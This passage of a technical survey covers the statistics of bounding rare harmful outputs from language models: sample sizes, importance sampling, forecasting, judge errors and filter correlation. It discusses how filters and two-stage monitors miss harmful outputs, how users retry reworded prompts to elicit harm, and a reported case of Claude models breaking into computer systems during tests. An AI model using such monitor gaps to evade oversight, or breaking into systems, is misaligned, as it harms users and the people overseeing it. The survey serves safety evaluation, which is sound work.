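After training, a developer can sample from the finished model without computing gradients, so much larger samples become practical. The easiest result to interpret is a sample with no harmful responses. If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%:

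$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with no failures, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. For 99% confidence, these numbers rise to about 46,000 and 4.6 million. They follow from the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero observed failures, and no method that relies only on counting independent responses can do better.

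A model usually has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test. A model whose true rate is one in 100,000 is ten times safer than required, but with 30,000 responses it passes only 74% of the time. At one in a million, it passes 97% of the time. A test that allows one harmful response is easier to pass, but it needs about 47,000 responses. The developer must choose between the two tests before looking at the results.

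The responses must also be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. Suppose a developer collects 30,000 responses by sampling 100 for each of 300 prompts. If the harm comes from one prompt in 10,000 that always gets a dangerous answer, there is a 97% chance that the 300 prompts include no such prompt. The sample would then contain no dangerous answers and would support the wrong conclusion. For a claim about the pooled distribution, the developer needs 30,000 separate prompts with one response to each.

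### Bounding the whole distribution at once

The zero-failure rule covers one definition of harm. To measure the share of responses below every cost threshold to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, the DKW inequality requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence and an accuracy of 0.0001, this requires about 184 million responses, more than 6,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule.

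Most of the extra responses are needed for precision in the middle of the distribution. The share of responses below the median has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, so measuring it to within 0.0001 takes about 96 million responses. In a tail with probability $p$, the standard error is only about $\sqrt{p/n}$. The DKW band has the same width everywhere, so a developer who uses it to study rare harms has to collect enough responses for precision at the median, which a safety test does not need. With the Berk-Jones curves, the number of responses needed in the tail grows only roughly as $1/p$.

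### The error in a measured CVaR

CVaR uses only the worst share α of the sample, so its accuracy depends on the number of tail responses, $n\alpha$. Let $m$ be the average amount by which tail costs exceed the threshold, which is CVaR minus VaR, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the costs inside the tail. For large samples, a standard statistical result gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{n\,\alpha}.$$

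The $s^2$ term comes from variation among tail costs, and the $m^2$ term comes from chance variation in how many responses land in the tail.

If costs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, $s$ and $m$ are both 1 at every threshold. A standard error of 0.1 then requires 1,900 responses at α = 0.1, about 20,000 at α = 0.01 and two million at α = 0.0001. In each case the tail contains about 200 responses. If extreme costs are more common than in this distribution, $s$ and $m$ grow as α shrinks, and the required number of responses rises faster. If the variance of the costs is infinite, the formula no longer applies.

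By this formula, the evaluations of risk-conditioned RLHF could describe only common failures. Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt and averaged the lowest-scoring share, which is 13 responses at α = 0.2. Averaging over many prompts makes the overall figure more precise, but a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in the samples for fewer than one prompt in 150.

A larger α does not help when a rare catastrophe dominates the tail. Model B from the earlier example, with its one catastrophe in 10,000 responses, has a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%. With a sample of 10,000 responses, the tail contains 500, but the standard error is also 20 because the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of catastrophes in the sample, which will typically be zero, one or two. Reducing the standard error to 2, a tenth of the true value, takes a million responses. More generally, measuring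 the rate $p$ of any yes-or-no harm with a relative standard error of 10% takes about $100/p$ responses, and CVaR then has the same relative error whatever α is.

General bounds on the whole distribution again require many more responses. Liu and colleagues prove that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein-1 distance divided by α. The distance between a sample and the true distribution typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so this bound on the error is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. Keeping the bound constant as α shrinks requires a number of responses proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, although the variance formula shows that a number proportional to $1/\alpha$ is often enough.

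### What a bound on average violation can miss

The bound that Melnyk and colleagues prove for AOT has this weakness too. Its stronger form limits the expected violation, an average over all quantile levels, to $C/\sqrt n$. Let $R$ be the largest possible penalty at one level. If the preferred scores fall short at only a fraction $p$ of levels, they add at most $pR$ to the average, however badly they fall short there. The bound can rule out such a failure only if

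$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}<pR,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2\frac{1}{p^2}.$$

$C$ is far larger than $R$, but even if the two were equal, excluding a complete failure at 0.01% of levels would take 100 million samples. Under that assumption, with the 60,000 pairs in the main experiment, the bound would allow a complete failure at about 0.4% of levels.

AOT may still remove such failures, but the bound does not guarantee it. Collecting more data is an inefficient way to get that guarantee, because ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many samples. Counting harmful responses from the finished model takes only ten times as many and measures the harm directly.

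The table compares these requirements at five harm rates. The DKW column uses 95% confidence and an accuracy equal to the harm rate. The last column assumes $C = R$, which is very favourable to the bound.

| Harm rate | Batches of 35 with a harmful response | Expected number in 60,000 examples | Clean responses for 95% confidence | Responses to measure the rate within 10% | Responses for DKW | Samples for the average-violation bound |
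|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 600 | 300 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.4% | 60 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.35% | 6 | 30,000 | 1 million | 184 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.035% | 0.6 | 300,000 | 10 million | 18 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 0.0035% | 0.06 | 3 million | 100 million | 1.8 trillion | 1 trillion |

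## Measuring how often rare harmful outputs occur

Repeated sampling can expose harmful answers that may not appear in a single response, as the earlier example of Llama-3.1-8B showed. Angell and colleagues ran that test on five small open models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The 313 requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and included no jailbreak (extra text meant to get around a model's safety training). A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table compares a single response, built from the most likely next token at each step, with 10,000 random samples per request.

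| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single response | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per request, but to more requests when there were over 1,000.

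The last column shows that many harm rates are above zero, but not how large they are. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million direct samples for each request. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which can require far fewer samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from an altered model in which harm is more common, then corrects for the alteration. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a response under the original model and $q(y\mid x)$ its probability under the altered one. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm rate for the prompt is

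$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the response's weight. If the altered model writes a response 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can.

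Suppose a model refuses a request 99.99% of the time, gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00002, and gives harmful answer B with probability 0.00008. An altered model refuses half the time, gives A with probability 0.1, and gives B with probability 0.4. Each harmful answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which is 0.0002 for both. In 100 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 10% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about a million responses to be as accurate.

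Now suppose the altered model still refuses half the time but gives A with probability 0.499 and B with probability 0.001. Answer A's weight falls to 0.00004 and B's rises to 0.08. About 90% of runs of 100 samples contain no B, and these give an estimate of about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. A run with one B gives about 0.0008, eight times the true rate. In a typical run all the observed weights are equal, so nothing in the sample shows that the more common harmful answer is missing.

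Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts that match these cases:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac1k\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of harmful responses differs from the original model's, with zero meaning the two are the same. The bracket equals 1 for the first altered model, about 640 for the second and about 10,000 for direct sampling. So, measured by variance, even the second altered model is about 16 times as efficient as direct sampling, but nine times out of ten it gives a falsely reassuring answer. Yang and colleagues therefore judge methods by the error, in factors of ten, that 95% of repeated runs stay within.

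### Savings on real models

Angell and colleagues shift the original model's internal activity as it writes, which gives them an altered model that refuses less often. A larger shift makes harm more common but the weights more uneven. To limit the unevenness, they can blend the two models' probabilities or have the original model finish a response that the altered one began. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then use the same altered model for every request.

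The researchers' estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples for harm rates near one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, which was the rarer behavior.

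Their evidence is strongest for harm rates well above one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful response 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests with no harmful direct samples, so the reference values for the remaining requests would average about 1.6 in 10,000, which is too high. Some of their estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low to check with 10,000 direct samples.

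Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, whose probabilities they could establish independently. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Training followed a smooth signal related to the event, so it could start before the event had appeared in any sample. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. These events were appearances of particular tokens, not harmful answers.

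Even so, the individual estimates were rough. With 128 samples from an altered GPT-2, 95% of runs came within a factor of 16 of the true probability, on average, for events rarer than $10^{-7}$. An event that happens once in 100 million responses could get an estimate anywhere from one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. If the training signal misses some way for the event to occur, the altered model may rarely produce the event that way, and the estimate will usually be too low.

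### Sampling from the original model

The weighted ensemble method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. It writes many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number. If 2 of 100 unfinished responses look dangerous, the method might continue with a total of 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0196. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses.

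The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the responses, but a poor grouping makes it noisier. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 responses. Their best grouping, based first on the model's internal activity and later on a toxicity score, needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling.

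They also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging five runs of 1,024 samples. The last column gives the standard error that direct sampling would have with the same total number of samples.

| Type of request | Harm rate in 10,000 direct samples | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, weighted ensemble | Standard error, direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
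| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% | 28% |

The weighted ensemble performed best in every comparison, but direct sampling would probably have done about as well, because these harms are common enough to count directly. The test is also weak evidence of how well importance sampling can work, because for the first two types of request, the altered model in these runs produced harmful answers less often than the original did and so offered no advantage.

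A clearer benefit of the weighted ensemble is that its samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in the story task until outputs exceeded it almost seven times as often. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling with an altered model gave an estimate 58% too low, while all four versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within 15%. An altered model aimed at the old definition may rarely write responses that count as harmful only under the new one.

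In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search for rare responses by repeatedly editing one response. Each step cuts the response at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If the new version has a higher score $s$, the method keeps it. If not, the method keeps the new version with probability $e^{\lambda(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})}$. With $\lambda=2$, a version that scores one point lower is kept 13.5% of the time. Over many steps, responses appear in proportion to $p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}$, so high scores become more common. To estimate how often high scores occur under the original model, the method combines runs at several values of $\lambda$ with ordinary samples.

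Dorman and colleagues used this method to estimate how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, it reached outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than those samples did. Using the full runs instead of half changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so those are probably reliable only to the nearest factor of ten.

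The method needs only the model's responses, so outside researchers could use it on a commercial model that lets them supply the start of a response. But it also needs a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to the rare outcome, which a yes-or-no harm label does not provide. Yang and colleagues report that in their tests the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They argue that small edits to one response rarely lead to very different responses in which the event occurs.

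### When the prompt is random

Harm can also be rare because few prompts cause it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by drawing random prompts and always taking the model's most likely next token. They tried to estimate how often a given token would come out, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They first ran three tiny language models on about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true rates, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

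Importance sampling over prompts worked best. A second approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates it to the rare outcome. One version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion combinations. This approach was less accurate than importance sampling, but it doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random.

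Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead apply multilevel splitting to the activations, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations reach the first level, and a tenth of those at each level reach the next, one in a million reaches the sixth. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. A weakness is that some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any real prompt.

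They also show that the ranking of methods depends on how costly underestimates are. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu introduce a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. When the score penalized both kinds of error about equally, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on two of the three tiny models and tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates are not certified bounds. Both papers tested only single tokens and prompts made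 of independently chosen tokens.

### From tested prompts to deployed ones

A model's harm rate may differ greatly between two wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings were not meant to trick the model being tested, but some changed its harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with another. Someone who tried the second wording ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

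The effect persisted in fresh samples. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully at least once in 100 samples for 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the wording that had the highest estimated rate.

A forecast for deployment therefore needs the distribution of harm rates across queries. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries with a harm rate of at most $\tau$. The worst of $n$ independent queries stays at or below $\tau$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(\tau)^n$. Therefore

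$$P(\text{worst harm rate}>\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 1,000 has a harm rate above 10%, a random sample of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance.

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst harm rates among the rest. This was an easy test of how well the method handles unseen queries, because a random split of the rewordings puts versions of almost every request in both groups. The method also cannot predict harm rates above the highest it has measured. If no tested query exceeds $\tau$, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1, and the predicted risk of exceeding $\tau$ is zero no matter how many queries follow.

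Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, to extrapolate further. Let $Q(n)$ be the harm rate that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k},$$

and estimate $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest harm rates in the test set. Suppose that one query in 100 has a harm rate of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as $n$ grew tenfold. Another quarter off gives $10^{-4.5}$, or about one in 30,000, for one query in 10,000. A further quarter gives about one in 2,400 for one query in 100,000.

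In tests on Claude models from 2024, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest harm rate among 90,000. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because that takes much less computation than sampling many responses. In a smaller test with sampled responses, the forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether any query would have a harm rate above 50%.

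The tested deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, so forecasts for billions of queries assume that the same pattern continues well beyond the tested range. They also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may break this assumption by changing their queries in response to the model.

A harm can be likely in deployment even if no single query has a high harm rate. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the expected number of harmful responses is one. The chance of at least one is

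$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx63\%.$$

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number of harmful responses and the chance of at least one as equal, but the two are close only when the expected number is much less than one. If one response in a million is harmful, three million queries give an expected number of three and a 95% chance of at least one. Liu, Didier and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which at the same rate would mean about 2,500 harmful responses a day.

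### When the judge is wrong

All of these estimates of harmful responses depend on the judge, and a small false-alarm rate matters much more when harm is rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is harmful. The judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The measured harm rate is then

$$0.0001\times0.9+0.9999\times0.001\approx0.00109,$$

which is eleven times too high. Only about 8% of the flagged responses are actually harmful.

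If both of the judge's error rates are known, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing by 0.899 (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) gives the true harm rate. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make this estimate badly wrong. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the estimate is about twice the true harm rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 100,000 responses that people have confirmed are harmless.

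Having people review only the flagged responses takes less work. In a million responses, the judge would flag about 1,090, and reviewers would confirm about 90 as harmful. The resulting estimate, 0.00009, is only 10% too low. But reviewers never see the harmful responses that the judge misses, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge doesn't detect.

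The share of requests that get at least one harmful response is especially sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.01% of responses, 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the observed share was only 17.9%, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. If they were equally likely on every request, a rate above about 0.002% would have produced a higher share. The judge may still make more mistakes on the other models' responses.

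Importance sampling does not remove false alarms either. In the first example above, the altered model refuses half as often as the original, so each refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 samples, the estimate rises by 0.02, which is 200 times the true harm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 95% of runs have no false alarms and give an estimate close to the true rate. The other 5% overestimate it by so much that the average over many runs is eleven times the true rate.

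## Which kind of guarantee fits which kind of harm

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on how severe its harmful responses are, as well as on its measured harm rate. One bad response in 10,000 is good if the worst mistake is a clumsy sentence, but terrible if it is a recipe for a more contagious virus. The right kind of guarantee therefore depends on the harm, and also on who chooses the prompts.

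| Kind of harm | Example | Guarantee that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harms that add up | A support chatbot wastes a minute of a customer's time | Limit on expected cost |
| Harms of graded severity | A medical assistant's errors range from a needless appointment to a delayed diagnosis | Limit on CVaR or another spectral risk measure |
| A single output that is a disaster | Working instructions for a biological weapon | Absolute bound on harm rate times volume, or a check on every output |
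| Harm that a user seeks out | Someone rewords a request for malware and retries until it works | Bound for the worst prompt |

### Mild harms that add up

Suppose a support chatbot answers 10 million questions a day, and 2% of its answers waste a minute of someone's time. The expected loss is 200,000 minutes a day. If the mistakes are independent, the actual loss will be within about 900 minutes of that figure on 95% of days. Because the total stays so close to its average, a cap on expected loss is enough.

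This reasoning fails if the mistakes have a common cause. If a faulty update ruins every answer on one day in 50 and there are no other mistakes, the average is still 2%, but customers lose 10 million minutes on that day. An average also doesn't show who bears the harm. If nearly all the wasted minutes fall on customers who write in one language, the developer needs a separate cap for that group.

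### Harms of graded severity

Suppose we score the harm of a needless appointment as 5 and the harm of a delayed diagnosis as 100. One medical assistant causes a needless appointment with 20% of its answers, and another delays a diagnosis with 1% of its answers. Both have an average harm of 1 per answer, but the average over the worst 5% of answers is 5 for the first and 20 for the second.

The second assistant is not obviously worse. If a delayed diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a needless appointment, the two assistants do equal harm on average, and CVaR counts severity twice. A developer with accurate estimates of severity and a stable mix of prompts could reasonably use average harm.

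However, learned costs are rarely accurate in this sense. A cost model trained on comparisons learns which answer people consider worse and how consistently they agree, but not how much worse it is. Extra weight on the tail gives some protection if the model underestimates severe harms. CVaR also protects against changes in the mix of prompts, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as common. With a tail of 5%, such a change could raise the second assistant's share of delayed diagnoses from 1% to 20%, which would raise its average cost to 20, its current CVaR. The tail fraction should be no larger than the frequency of the harm that matters most, because CVaR averages rarer harms with milder outcomes.

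Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical deployment may need almost no tolerance for harmful outputs, while a general assistant can accept more risk. The amount of risk a developer accepts depends on the threshold, which RAD measures from a reference policy. The quantile weights, which they suggest choosing to suit each deployment, determine only how much severe harms count relative to mild ones.

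### Better than a reference, or safe enough

Dominance over a reference policy is a relative guarantee. Suppose the reference policy's answers have a cost of 1,000 on two requests in every 1,000 and a cost of 1 on the rest. A new policy's answers have a cost of 900 on one request in every 1,000 and a cost of 0 on the rest. The new policy is better at every quantile, but it still gives about 1,000 severely harmful answers per million requests. In RAD's experiments, only 55% of the reference policy's responses were safe, so a model could improve on it a great deal and still be unfit for release.

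A clear advantage of relative guarantees is that dominance depends only on how outcomes are ranked by severity, so it holds under any rescaling of the severity scores that preserves the ranking. People who agree that malware is worse than an insult, but disagree about how much worse, can still agree that one model dominates another. This makes dominance useful for deciding whether to replace a model already in service.

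A new model that causes less harm per response can still cause more harm in total. If it causes half as much harm per response but people use it three times as much, total harm rises by half. Harm rates can also rise over a series of releases when each is compared only with the previous one. Exact dominance, meaning harm that is no higher at every quantile, carries over from one release to the next, but real tests allow for error. If each of 20 releases may have a harm rate 5% above the previous one's, the last may have 2.65 times the original rate. Comparing every release with the same reference avoids this drift. If developers also establish an absolute bound on the reference's harm rate, any model that dominates the reference meets that bound too.

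### When a single output is a disaster

When a single harmful output would be a disaster, the relevant quantity is the chance that one ever occurs. Over $N$ responses with a harm rate of $p$, this chance is at most $Np$, even if the failures are correlated. Guaranteeing that it stays below 1% over a billion responses requires a harm rate below one in 100 billion.

Showing this by direct testing with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ clean responses, or 300 billion. That is 300 times as many responses as the deployment will produce, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size. Direct testing is feasible for a specialist tool that gives 1,000 answers a year, which would need 300,000 test responses, but not for a popular chatbot.

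Narrowing the claim to one kind of request can reduce the testing required. If only one request in 10,000 touches on dangerous biology, a billion requests include 100,000 of them, and testing that group takes 30 million responses. The developer then needs another reason to believe that the remaining requests can never lead to the disaster.

### A filter that misses 1%

The alternative is to check every output before it reaches the user. This provides a sample-level guarantee only when the check is exact. For example, payment software that rejects every transfer above $100 enforces that limit on each transfer. A classifier that looks for harmful responses sometimes errs. Its miss rate, the share of harmful responses it lets through, is a distribution-level quantity that depends on which harmful responses it receives.

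Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and a filter misses 1% of them. Out of a billion responses, 100,000 are harmful and 1,000 get past the filter. Adding a second filter that also misses 1% would reduce this to 10 if the two filters' misses were independent. If both filters have miss rate $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss a harmful response is

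$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Harmful responses that both filters miss | Number reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

If the filters' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, 11 times as many harmful responses get through as when the errors are independent. Errors can easily be correlated if the filters learned from the same examples or if neither handles some language well.

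Multiplying the model's harm rate by the filter's miss rate can underestimate how many harmful responses get through. A developer may measure a 1% miss rate on a standard collection of harmful texts, but in use the filter will receive only the harmful responses that the model still writes after safety training. If the model and the filter were trained on the same labelled examples, those responses will tend to be of kinds that the examples lacked. If the filter misses half of 100,000 such responses, 50,000 get through instead of the 1,000 predicted by the 1% rate.

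The AI company Anthropic also missed a whole group of transcripts at once when it searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

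Two stages arranged this way save work, but they don't reduce misses, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. If each stage misses 1% of the cases it receives, together they miss 1.99%. Two filters reduce misses only if both check every response and either can block it.

### A user who picks the prompt and retries

A low average harm rate over prompts does not protect against a user who chooses the prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the others never do. The average harm rate is one in a million, but a user who finds a bad prompt and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

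If the worst prompt has a harm rate of $p_{\max}$, a user with $k$ attempts succeeds with probability at most $k\,p_{\max}$. To use this bound to keep the chance of success within 1% over 1,000 attempts, $p_{\max}$ must be at most one in 100,000. A developer can establish this for a single prompt with about 300,000 harmless responses, but it must hold for every prompt the user could write. Testing a random sample of prompts limits only the share of bad ones. If one in 10,000 of a trillion possible prompts is bad, there are still 100 million to find. Testing nearby wordings isn't enough either, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude.

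The developer can also reduce $k$, for example by suspending accounts after repeated dangerous requests. If the number of attempts falls from 1,000 to 10, a model with a harm rate 100 times higher can meet the same 1% limit. But someone with 100 accounts still has 1,000 attempts.

### Whether a small probability can always be made large

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a bound for the worst prompt may be impossible as long as a model retains any tendency to behave badly. They score sentences from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and describe the model's output before any prompt as a mixture of two components:

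$$P=w\,P_-+(1-w)\,P_+.$$

$P_-$ is the ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $w$ is the weight of $P_-$ (α in the paper). Alignment training makes $w$ small. The main theorem assumes that $w$ is positive and that $P_-$ has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence averages more than a fixed amount $b$ (β in the paper), however much text $P_-$ has already written.

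Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The prompt needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac1w+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences. The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component the text comes from. Conditioning on a prompt changes the weights of the components, as in Bayes' rule, and with enough evidence any fixed starting weight becomes unimportant.

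The length grows only logarithmically as $w$ shrinks. With $b=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $w$ at one in a million, the formula gives 1.8 sentences. Making $w$ a million times smaller raises this only to 3.1. Under stronger assumptions, a fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation adds an amount proportional to the instruction's length. Generating 1,000 responses and returning the best-behaved one adds only $\ln(1000)/b$, or 0.7 sentences.

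Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that alignment training makes the bad component rarer but more distinct. In their experiments, the estimated $b$ was about five times higher for a Llama 2 model after alignment than before. If training lowered $w$ from one in 100 to one in 100 million but raised $b$ from 2 to 10, the formula's result would fall from 4.1 sentences to 2.2.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's abstract, which describes it as covering any behaviour with a nonzero probability. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, harm has a nonzero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. This model does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because no component with a fixed weight in the mixture keeps behaving badly through a long text. Real models do respond to prompts, but whether they contain components like $P_-$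 is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract such components. Their experiments used separately trained models as stand-ins and measured agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are far from catastrophic.

The formula gives a sufficient prompt length, so shorter prompts may also work. It therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that limits on prompt length could protect a well-aligned model. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that can refuse. Choosing the best of $n$ responses always returns one of them, even if all are bad, whereas a filter can return none. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it runs. Their result is still a good reason not to treat a very low harm rate on ordinary prompts as evidence about the worst prompt.

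### Whether average performance can be enough

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when good average performance would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot matter much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. These periods must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system.

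Let $\rho$ now be the most that one decision can change the total value achieved, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most proportional to

$$\rho\,k\sqrt T.$$

The loss per decision is then proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt T$, so it shrinks over time. Suppose one decision can cost at most $1, training lags by 1,000 decisions, and the constant of proportionality is 1. After 10 billion decisions, the bound is 1 cent per decision. But the bound is useless if a single decision can cost a trillion dollars.

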